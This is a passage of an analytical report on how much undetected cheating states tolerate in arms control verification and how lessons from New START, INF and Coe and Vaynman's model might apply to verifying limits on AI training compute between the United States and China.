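In *Trust but Quantify* (Uppsala University, September 2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues compared 31 arms control agreements to see whether more dangerous weapons had stronger verification. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections are automatic, what the agreement provides for national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

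Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. But there were many exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, yet it scores only five points higher than a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory, scores above the average for high-risk agreements even though it banned no weapons. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The American and Soviet governments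 each wanted strict checks on the other and were able to demand them. Agreements with many members tended to have weaker verification, even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

The decimal places make the scores look more precise than they are. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, giving 2 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, 1.5 each to automatic inspections and the phases covered, and less to the other two features. Their online tool lets users change the weights, and the ranking changes with them. An agreement that relies on satellites will score badly under the chosen weights, however well the satellites work. The project also came out of a two-day research event. The scores measure what the agreements provide for, so they can't show how likely the verifier was to catch a violation.

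The comparison therefore gives only modest support to a stricter standard for AI. Governments have tended to demand stricter verification when weapons were more dangerous, but danger alone was not enough to get it. An agreement between only the United States and China would resemble the bilateral treaties at the top of the table if both wanted strict checks. Wan and colleagues expect that reporting duties and inspections triggered by specific events would be easier to achieve for AI than deep access to systems and training data.

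### A rival's advantage and a shared catastrophe

People who argue that the stakes of AI are uniquely high often have in mind either a rival gaining a decisive advantage or an AI system causing a catastrophe, whoever built it. A verification standard that is adequate for one of these harms may be inadequate for the other.

An advantage is relative, so a government can protect itself by staying close to the frontier, keeping chips in reserve or improving its defences. It also has only a few serious rivals to watch, and can try to deter them. The demand for 96 per cent applies here only if the cheat expects a huge gain.

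The risk of catastrophe depends as much on the number of projects as on their size. Suppose 20 governments or companies could each build a dangerous system, each has a 5 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and the verifier stops 90 per cent of attempts in time. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 9.5 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the verifier would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts. If only one in ten of the projects it missed would cause a catastrophe, stopping 90 per cent would be enough to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe to about 1 per cent.

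Deterrence also works differently for AI, because a government that understood the danger of such a system would not want to build it, even in secret. The projects most likely to go ahead are therefore those whose leaders underestimate the danger. Punishment afterwards would not undo the damage, so the verifier has to stop the project. Verification fails if it deters most governments but misses the most reckless one.

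Searching harder for hidden projects would not prevent a catastrophe caused by a declared one. Under Daley's agreement, both countries could openly train a dangerous model and still comply in full. Preventing that requires checks on what the declared models can do and how their developers control them. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. From her reading of METR's findings, Cotra thought it already had.

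## Why states tolerate different amounts of undetected cheating

Two governments can agree on the stakes and on what the sensors can do, and still set different standards for verification. One reason is that a government that asks for inspections usually has to accept them too, and inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) modeled this problem to explain why most rivals never limit their weapons.

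### Enough monitoring to reassure, but not enough to expose

In the model, a prover may secretly try to build a weapon. Each attempt costs it k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt succeeds, everyone can see the weapon. If it fails, the verifier detects the attempt with probability τ. Without an agreement, the prover arms, and the verifier tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. Because arming and war are expensive, both sides would be better off with a deal in which the prover refrains and the verifier rewards it, for example by conceding more in their other disputes.

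Call the largest reward the verifier can afford S, and call G the value of a finished weapon to the prover, compared with being caught and punished. A cheating prover loses the reward if it succeeds, or if it fails and the verifier notices. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, it complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 20, G is 60, k is 1 and λ, the prover's chance of success each round, is 10 per cent. Cheating is worth 5 a round (0.1 × 60 − 1), and the verifier needs a detection probability of about 17 per cent to deter it. If λ is 20 per cent instead, cheating is worth 11 a round and the verifier needs a detection probability of about 44 per cent.

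This is the lower limit on monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The upper limit, the security requirement, protects the prover. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, the verifier would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, and a prover that expects this will keep the inspectors out. Suppose the upper limit in this example is 30 per cent. If the prover works slowly, the two sides can agree on any level between 17 and 30 per cent. If it works fast, the verifier needs 44 per cent, which is more than the prover will accept, so there is no deal.

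If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The verifier could demand near-perfect monitoring, see any cheating at once, and respond as it would have without an agreement. On this reasoning, a huge gain from AI would rule out an agreement only if checking compliance also exposed important secrets.

That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that inspectors with enough access can detect everything and that the verifier would be as ready to respond under the agreement as without one. Senator Smith doubted the second assumption in the case of nuclear testing. The conclusion also assumes that a finished weapon would not stay hidden, but a finished AI model might. Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms, though they acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

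### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the palaces big enough to hide weapons work were also his homes. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites like these, and captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing the danger. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

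This is good evidence that Saddam feared the inspections, but weaker evidence that he would otherwise have accepted them, because Coe and Vaynman also report that he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear if one was being built. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

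The US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles are the best test, because the inspection plan changed while the weapons stayed the same. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals used secrecy more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. The INF Treaty followed in 1987. Relations had also improved by then, so the new inspection plan does not fully explain the agreement.

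### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why it is easier to reach agreements on some technologies than others. They examined how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each one. Verifiers need closer monitoring when the uses are hard to distinguish, and inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread.

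| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move into the worst category. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the armed forces were using satellites for many more purposes. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and three rounds of talks failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections to check a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

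American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze the number of long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit it in 1972. Vaynman's two papers explain the later success differently. Her paper with Coe credits better satellites, while her paper with Volpe gives more weight to the missiles' move into underground silos, which made them look different from the rockets used for space launches. Both changes probably helped. The move to silos suggests that an AI agreement could become easier to verify if governments kept large training clusters apart from other computing, even if the sensors did not improve.

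Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category and expect limits on its military uses to fail. They suggest regulating what states do with it, but concede that other states could then respond only after the harm was done. Their argument is about software that looks the same in a weapon and in an office, whereas a compute limit applies to clusters of chips, which Daley places somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at the same time. A limit on training runs should therefore be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, though inspectors would still see much that the host wants to keep secret.

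### How sure a government is about its rival

The standard also depends on what a government believes about the other side. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in one country makes agreements more likely because its rivals become less sure what to expect. Friendly governments that had relied on informal restraint then want a written agreement with some exchange of information, which Vaynman calls hedging. Hostile governments that had seen no point in negotiating may take a chance on a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this risking.

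Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies, −30 if the rival cheats undetected and −5 if the rival cheats and is caught.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value with 30 per cent detection | Value with 90 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6.75 | 8.25 |
| 50 per cent | −6.25 | 1.25 |
| 90 per cent | −19.25 | −5.75 |

A government that mostly trusts its rival gains only 1.5 from the better monitoring and may not think that gain is worth the cost or the intrusion. A government that is sure its rival will cheat should refuse the agreement with either level of monitoring. Intrusive monitoring determines whether the agreement is worth having only for the government in the middle row.

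Vaynman also uses the INF Treaty as an example, and thinks each side's doubts about the other's leaders probably helped make it possible. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers noted that the Iran–Contra scandal and the midterm elections had weakened Reagan. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his own advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. This is compatible with Vaynman's work with Coe, since doubt could have made the treaty worth the risk while limited inspections kept that risk small enough. But we can't tell from one treaty how much each contributed.

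### Adequacy as a political settlement

These accounts treat each state as a single decision-maker, while Nancy Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* focuses on the arguments inside governments. She connects each American verification standard to a view of what made the world dangerous. People who wanted no limits on American power demanded "foolproof" verification. Those who mainly feared that a crisis or an arms race would lead to nuclear war accepted "adequate" verification. Reagan's officials blamed the danger on an aggressive Soviet leadership and wanted "effective" verification, because they thought even low-level cheating could give Moscow an advantage.

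Better instruments can't settle a disagreement about Soviet intentions. In Gallagher's account, a standard lasts only while one set of assumptions dominates, or while people with different assumptions want the same measures for different reasons. For example, some of Reagan's officials demanded on-site inspections because they were confident Moscow would refuse, while Reagan hoped it would accept.

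Krass argued that disputes about verification stand in for disputes about doctrine. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, objects to treating them as a by-product, because judging whether a rival is cooperating is itself a political problem. Governments that sincerely want an agreement can therefore still fail to design acceptable checks, and opponents of the agreement deliberately make this harder.

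It is easier to judge whether a state's demand for inspection is sincere once the other side accepts it. In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered to allow international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. According to Krass's chapter for SIPRI, the American delegate welcomed the offer as a reversal of the Soviet position. The United States nevertheless broke off the talks and later withdrew its own earlier proposals, which suggests that inspection had not been the only obstacle.

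Daley extends Gallagher's argument to AI and adds domestic politics to the loop between fear of spying and doubt about compliance. Opponents of an agreement use doubt about compliance to demand a higher standard of verification, and meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the upper limit on monitoring falls while the lower limit rises. Suppose two governments could accept any detection probability between 40 and 60 per cent. If new analytical tools can extract more secrets from the same records, the upper limit might fall to 50. If opponents then persuade a legislature to insist on at least 55, a deal becomes impossible, even though the sensors are as good as before.

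Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design monitoring so that the prover can check what the verifier has collected and learned. The sensor at the missile factory did something similar. He also wants experts from both sides to test possible methods of evasion together before negotiating positions harden, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. He doubts that either measure would fully break the loop.

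The INF talks suggest that demands for verification can also fall. American officials lowered theirs when they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Similarly, a legislator who wants access to every Chinese data centre may ask for less after hearing from American AI companies that would have to admit Chinese inspectors. This can happen only if inspections are reciprocal and the companies join the debate before the standard is set.

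### Washington asked about adequacy, Moscow about legitimacy

For most of the Cold War, the superpowers had different concerns about verification. Krass writes in his SIPRI chapter that the United States worried about the minimum amount it could accept, while the Soviet Union worried about the maximum it could tolerate. In a count of their verification proposals, 20 of the 22 American ones included intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of the 9 Soviet ones.

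Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on disarmament first and regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. Their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The fear of espionage had a basis. When President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" in 1955, under which each country could fly reconnaissance aircraft over the other, the United States already had enough weapons to attack the Soviet nuclear forces but lacked good information about where they were.

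Much of the difference came from how open the two societies were. Moscow could learn much from American newspapers and congressional hearings, as Dewey also pointed out, so it needed inspectors less. Soviet negotiators did worry about verification when public sources lacked the information they needed. They tried hard to limit cruise missiles, which look the same from outside whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

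A small group of Soviet leaders could decide among themselves to accept a risk, but an American president who wants a treaty has to persuade two-thirds of the Senate, whose members differ widely in how much they trust the other side. In the exchange *Wellen and Ford*, Ford suggests that American conservatives worry more about verification because they have less faith in an adversary's good intentions. President Carter could have submitted SALT II as an ordinary agreement, which needs only simple majorities in both houses, but he feared that this would look like an attempt to avoid the Senate. Gallagher thinks that after New START, any agreement the Obama administration could get through the Senate was unlikely to be acceptable to Russia.

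A state's own intelligence capabilities affect what verification it demands and which methods it considers legitimate. The Soviet Union called American satellite photography a violation of international law but dropped the objection in 1963. According to *Technology and politics*, this was most likely because Soviet leaders had realised how useful such satellites would be to them. The Soviet Union never accepted American listening stations in other countries as legitimate.

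The United States depended on friendly countries to host those stations. When it lost its posts in Iran, several influential senators doubted that it could still verify SALT II. Allies can also push for leniency. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, told Congress that Washington had delayed publishing its 1984 accusations against Moscow partly because allies took the violations less seriously.

Past deception can raise the standard so high that no evidence satisfies it. Coe and Vaynman note that American analysts found no direct evidence of continuing weapons programmes in Iraq in 2002 and attributed this to the country's proven skill at concealment.

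### The United States, China and countries without frontier developers

How these differences would affect AI talks can be inferred from the Cold War and the countries' present circumstances, but not from negotiating positions they have taken.

The United States would probably argue again about how much verification is adequate. A treaty would still need the votes of 67 senators, and some would cite earlier Soviet and Russian violations. A president could try to use an ordinary agreement instead, but would run the same political risk that Carter feared. Private companies would be the Americans with the most to hide, and AI laboratories may not want Chinese engineers on their premises. Defence companies raised a similar concern in the Cold War, when William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told a senator that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not like Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

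China would probably be more concerned with legitimacy. Its leaders don't need the votes of an independent legislature, and its government is more secretive. Inspectors could learn how many advanced chips it has, where they are and how it obtained them, which would help Washington tighten its export controls. China also has less computing power, which gives it some of the reason Britain once had to hide how little it had. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that Beijing seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States, although they were writing mainly about military power in general.

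However, China might need inspectors more than the Soviet Union did. American society is open, but its AI laboratories are much less so, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. Chinese analysts can't learn from congressional hearings what a laboratory's internal models do. If Beijing wanted warning of a sudden American advance, it might have to ask for access to American laboratories, which would make it harder to call American requests illegitimate.

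Countries without frontier developers would have little to lose from inspections and few means of conducting them. Sweden and Japan were in a similar position during the Cold War and made more verification proposals than either superpower, according to Krass's SIPRI chapter. Both wanted international agencies with their own satellites and seismometers. The Seabed Treaty showed why such agencies were wanted, since it gives every member the right to check suspicious activity on the ocean floor, but only the superpowers had the equipment.

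Such countries would therefore probably prefer an international inspectorate to a private arrangement between Washington and Beijing. The British prime minister's call for independent checks is consistent with this preference, though Britain is an imperfect example because Google DeepMind is based there. Countries that host many chips could bargain for access to the findings, since Daley thinks a real agreement would need their cooperation. During the Cold War, however, countries that allowed American or Soviet listening stations on their territory received aid or protection but had no right to the data.

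### Whether leaders demand more certainty than followers

It seems natural for the country that is ahead to tolerate less undetected cheating, because it has a lead to lose and would probably keep it without an agreement.

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its plan for abolishing them required a working control system before it gave up its own. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first. By 1972 the two sides were roughly equal, and the United States accepted a treaty without inspectors. Its shrinking lead may explain the change, but so may improvements in satellites.

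Later events count against the claim. According to Gallagher, critics of the SALT agreements thought the Soviet Union was using them to gain nuclear superiority. Reagan's officials, many of whom shared this fear, then demanded more certainty because they thought the United States was losing its lead. The interwar case is mixed. France wanted inspections to keep Germany weaker than itself, as the claim predicts, but Britain refused them because of its own weakness.

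Daley expects a follower to welcome monitoring that a leader avoids. But the Soviet Union was behind in the 1950s and resisted monitoring, probably because a follower wants to watch the leader without being watched itself. At most, we can say that a state has more to lose from being deceived when it has a lead, and from being inspected when it has a weakness. Which risk matters more depends on what the inspectors would see.

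A state that led in AI and expected its lead to become permanent might set a verification standard that it knew its rival could not meet. An American demand for near certainty could therefore come from fear of Chinese cheating or from a wish to avoid any limits. If China accepted most of the demand, the American response would help show which motive was behind it.

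## Verification as reassurance that builds up over time

A government can sign an agreement while it still doubts that its rival will comply, then revise those doubts as reports and inspections come in. On this view, each check that finds no violation gives the government slightly more reason to believe its rival is complying, though verification never proves it. The government keeps deciding whether it is confident enough to stay in the agreement.

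In the last chapter of the 1985 SIPRI book, Krass wrote that verification deters violations by threatening to expose them and builds confidence in a treaty by showing that the parties are keeping it. The same inspections usually serve both purposes, but he warned that each purpose can undermine the other. Monitors who try to catch everything collect so much ambiguous evidence that suspicion grows even when nobody is cheating, while those who mainly want to reassure can become complacent, which may tempt the other side to stretch the limits. He thought no formula could find the right balance.

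### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and has a yearly check that would catch a cheat 30 per cent of the time. An honest rival always passes. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would be cheating, and the check would miss 14 of them. The 80 honest ones would also pass, so 14 of the 94 that passed would be cheats, or 14.9 per cent. After n clean years,

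suspicion = (0.2 × 0.7^n) / (0.2 × 0.7^n + 0.8)

After ten clean years the suspicion is about 0.7 per cent, provided that each year's check is independent of the others.

It falls much less if the rival might have a hidden site that escapes every check. The table shows what happens if no cheat has such a site, if one in ten does, and if half do.

| Clean years | No hidden site | One cheat in ten has one | Half of cheats have one |
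|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 15.4% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 11.1% |

In the last column, the second decade of inspections barely reduces suspicion. If every cheat had a hidden site, suspicion would stay at 20 per cent however long inspections continued, because inspectors would find nothing whether or not a party was cheating. Iraq's clean record before 1991 should not have reassured anyone that it had no hidden sites, because inspectors visited only declared ones.

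False alarms also slow the build-up of confidence. Suppose the check flags an honest rival 5 per cent of the time. After five clean years the suspicion is 5.2 per cent. An alarm is six times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest rival, so one alarm would raise the suspicion to about 25 per cent, higher than at the start. One unexplained alarm therefore cancels almost six clean years, which illustrates Krass's first warning. If the two sides can find an innocent explanation, they recover most of the lost confidence, so the regular consultations that Krass favoured would be valuable.

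The starting point matters too. An official who begins 90 per cent sure that the rival is cheating would still be 20 per cent sure after ten clean years, as suspicious as the first government was at the start. If that official also thinks that half of all cheats have a hidden site, the figure after ten years would be 82 per cent. Two people can therefore update correctly on the same inspections and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about what the inspections could have found.

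Krass expected less reassurance than this arithmetic implies. He believed that governments tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes they already have, so a bad political atmosphere would affect how they read the evidence more than the evidence would improve the atmosphere. Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate START for the United States, gives a supporting example in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014). He recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, although the inspectors had unlimited access and a Scud is hard to overlook.

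### Six layers of evidence

Confidence can come from waiting ten years or from using several different checks at once. Harack and colleagues give the example of two mechanisms that a cheat could evade 20 per cent and 5 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the cheat evades both only 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.05), and a clean result from both reduces a 20 per cent suspicion of cheating to 0.25 per cent. But if every trick that defeats the stronger mechanism also defeats the weaker one, the cheat evades both 5 per cent of the time. The weaker mechanism then adds nothing, and the suspicion falls only to 1.2 per cent.

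Baker and colleagues designed their six layers with this in mind. Each layer, if fully built, would check every part of an agreement on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make the chips keep a signed record of what they ran | Some features are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
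| Analog sensors | Measure things such as power use, and rerun parts of the declared work on trusted chips | Needs research, new sensors and secure places to do the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Question staff on a narrow list of agreed subjects | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the results |

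The first three layers should give more precise answers, but they will take longer. Security features are the least certain, because the same chip has to do the work and report on it accurately. Security researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers can't repair most flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. Power sensors have made progress since 2025, as the error rates measured by Kimpson and others show, but nobody has tested them against a determined state.

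Suppose that each of the six layers had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat in a year. One clean year would reduce a 20 per cent suspicion to 2.9 per cent, as much as six clean years with a single layer. If the three hardware layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the six would be equivalent to only two independent layers, and one clean year would reduce the suspicion to 10.9 per cent.

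The truth is probably somewhere in between. The hardware layers all need trustworthy chips and software, so a flaw in a shared component could defeat several at once. Similarly, a small, loyal team would weaken all the layers based on people. Harack and colleagues are particularly doubtful about whistleblower programmes. They expect these to help in fairly open settings such as academic research, but not in military or secret government projects, where the state can choose who knows about a violation and threaten those people's families.

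Automation could weaken these layers further. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people could reveal a violation, though some would still have to build the data centres and run the organisation.

Dependence between layers can also help the verifier. A government that wants to defeat the hardware checks needs people to find a flaw, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into a factory, and any of them might report it. A government could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how. In both cases, trying to escape one layer creates evidence that another could find. This strengthens the case for starting with whistleblowers and interviews, even though they may be unreliable on their own. Extra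 layers help only against the ways of cheating they cover, since a cheat will look for the one that is least well covered.

### What New START built up and what the parties lost

New START ran for 15 years, and confidence both grew and faded in that time. From 2011 each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Both used the full quota in the first year, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

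Inspectors checked information the two sides had already exchanged. Twice a year each side declared how many warheads it had deployed in total and how many were at each missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The two sides also notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and by the time Ifft wrote they had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number.

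This information became more useful as it accumulated. In a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the United States to learn "each missile and heavy bomber's deployment and maintenance routine". A false declaration would then have to be consistent with years of earlier declarations and with satellite observations. The inspections also served Krass's first purpose. Edward Warner, the Pentagon's representative at the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other had a good chance of spotting a discrepancy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

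Some confidence had already carried over from START. Ifft writes that both sides' experience with that treaty, along with better relations and the closure of many bases, persuaded them that they could inspect the destruction of weapons less often. They also dropped the right to carry out challenge inspections at suspicious sites, which START had included, because they had not needed it.

In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts, and inspections never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It stopped sending data and notifications but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response.

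American confidence that Russia was within New START's warhead limit declined slowly. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. Two years later, in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the department could no longer say that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department still had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale violation.

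So without inspections or data, American intelligence could still meet something like Harold Brown's old standard, but it could no longer judge small violations. It lacked a recent total to start from, figures for each base, and the chance to count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. The report says inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty, but calls the missing information "uniquely valuable". It adds that the risk of an inspection may also have discouraged Russia from making false declarations.

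Old inspections lose their value partly because an honest rival may later start to cheat. Suppose the chance of this is 2 per cent each year. Ten clean years then reduce a 20 per cent suspicion to 5.4 per cent, instead of the 0.7 per cent calculated earlier, and further clean years can never bring it below about 4.8 per cent. If the checks stop after ten years, the suspicion rises to 14.5 per cent within five years and passes 20 per cent in the ninth year without checks.

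New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). President Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. In late September 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported a Kremlin spokesman's complaint that talks on a replacement should already have begun.

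The Senate also lost a source of information. While New START was in force, the executive branch had to certify every year that American satellites and other systems could monitor Russian compliance, and had to report any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* proposes that Congress restore the important ones of these requirements by law.

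### Ways to start small

Scientists can begin building confidence before governments agree on a treaty. In 1976, twenty years before the comprehensive test ban treaty, a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries worked out how to share data on earthquakes and explosions. They ran a first worldwide trial in 1984, exchanging mostly basic measurements, and a second in 1991, when they also exchanged full recordings. A third began in 1995. The treaty's negotiators then based its seismic monitoring on a system the group had tested.

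The American and Chinese governments could sponsor similar trials for AI without committing to any limits. Engineers from both countries could take turns trying to hide a training run from agreed sensors on a small cluster. The trials would improve the sensors and produce an estimate of the detection probability that both sides believed. In the arithmetic above, a clean inspection is reassuring only because the government accepts that the check would catch 30 per cent of cheats.

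Trials can also fail. Ifft describes the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. It made some progress but ended in 2002. He also regrets that Washington and Moscow failed to agree on monitoring at a Russian site, built with American help, for storing bomb material. They could have learned there how to carry out such monitoring.

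Pilots of AI verification have so far been small. Amodo's trial of verification hardware covers a single rack. In another pilot, mentioned by Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, to run safety tests using confidential computing. Everyone involved presumably wanted it to work, so it gives little evidence of how the method would perform against a hostile state. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one major type of verification hardware in 2024, and between $2 million and $10 million announced for a broader group of projects in 2025. They recommend pilots first, then attacks by the best available security experts, and only then mass production.

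An agreement can also take effect gradually. Harack and colleagues note that parties to past agreements have particularly feared sudden shifts in power during implementation, and suggest several ways to slow that process.

Cryptographic escrow is one way to build reassurance over time. A government lists its sensitive data centres but hands over only a digital fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the entry, but it exposes any later change to it. The government then reveals entries over time or when challenged, and the delay can shrink as confidence grows. Suppose the list has 200 entries, five of them false, and the verifier picks 20 at random to open and inspect each year. The verifier would have about a 41 per cent chance of opening at least one false entry in the first year. If it never opened any, every entry could be false without the verifier finding out. Even a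 perfect escrow can't reveal sites that the government left off the list.

A government could also exempt a few sites or computing jobs at first, and fewer later. The exemptions would show roughly how much computing the government wanted to keep private. Neutral inspectors could make the first visits, and the rival's own inspectors could take over later. Or the verifier could begin by checking models only after training. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this would be too late to prevent a forbidden run, but they think it could be a first step towards earlier checks. Some agreements, such as sharing knowledge of AI risks or pooling resources for a common project, are already fairly easy to verify and could come before any limits.

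### Complacency, patience and speed

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a clean record should reassure anyone. Their first worry is that after several quiet years, officials will come to see inspections as a waste of money and cut them. John Bolton, a former State Department official, made a version of this complaint while New START was under negotiation. In a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, he warned that the United States had already lost important checks from START. American assessments up to 2024 don't suggest that Russia built a large hidden force under the lighter checks, although lighter checks would also have been less likely to reveal one.

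The deterrence condition limits how far a verifier can safely relax. If the loss from discovery is four times the gain from cheating, the chance of detection has to stay above 20 per cent, however honest the rival has been. A verifier with a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating could cut back a little after ten years without finding any, but going below 20 per cent would make cheating worthwhile. Fixing a minimum number of inspections in the agreement would keep officials who have stopped worrying from cutting too many.

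A patient cheat is harder to deal with. It complies for years, collects the benefits, and breaks the agreement once the other side has relaxed. Krass thought it an excellent sign that a state meant to comply if it was willing to declare its facilities and admit inspectors, but a patient cheat would do the same. The arithmetic is the same as for the hidden site. If half of the original 20 per cent suspicion comes from the possibility that the rival is waiting for a better moment, ten clean years reduce the total only to 11.4 per cent.

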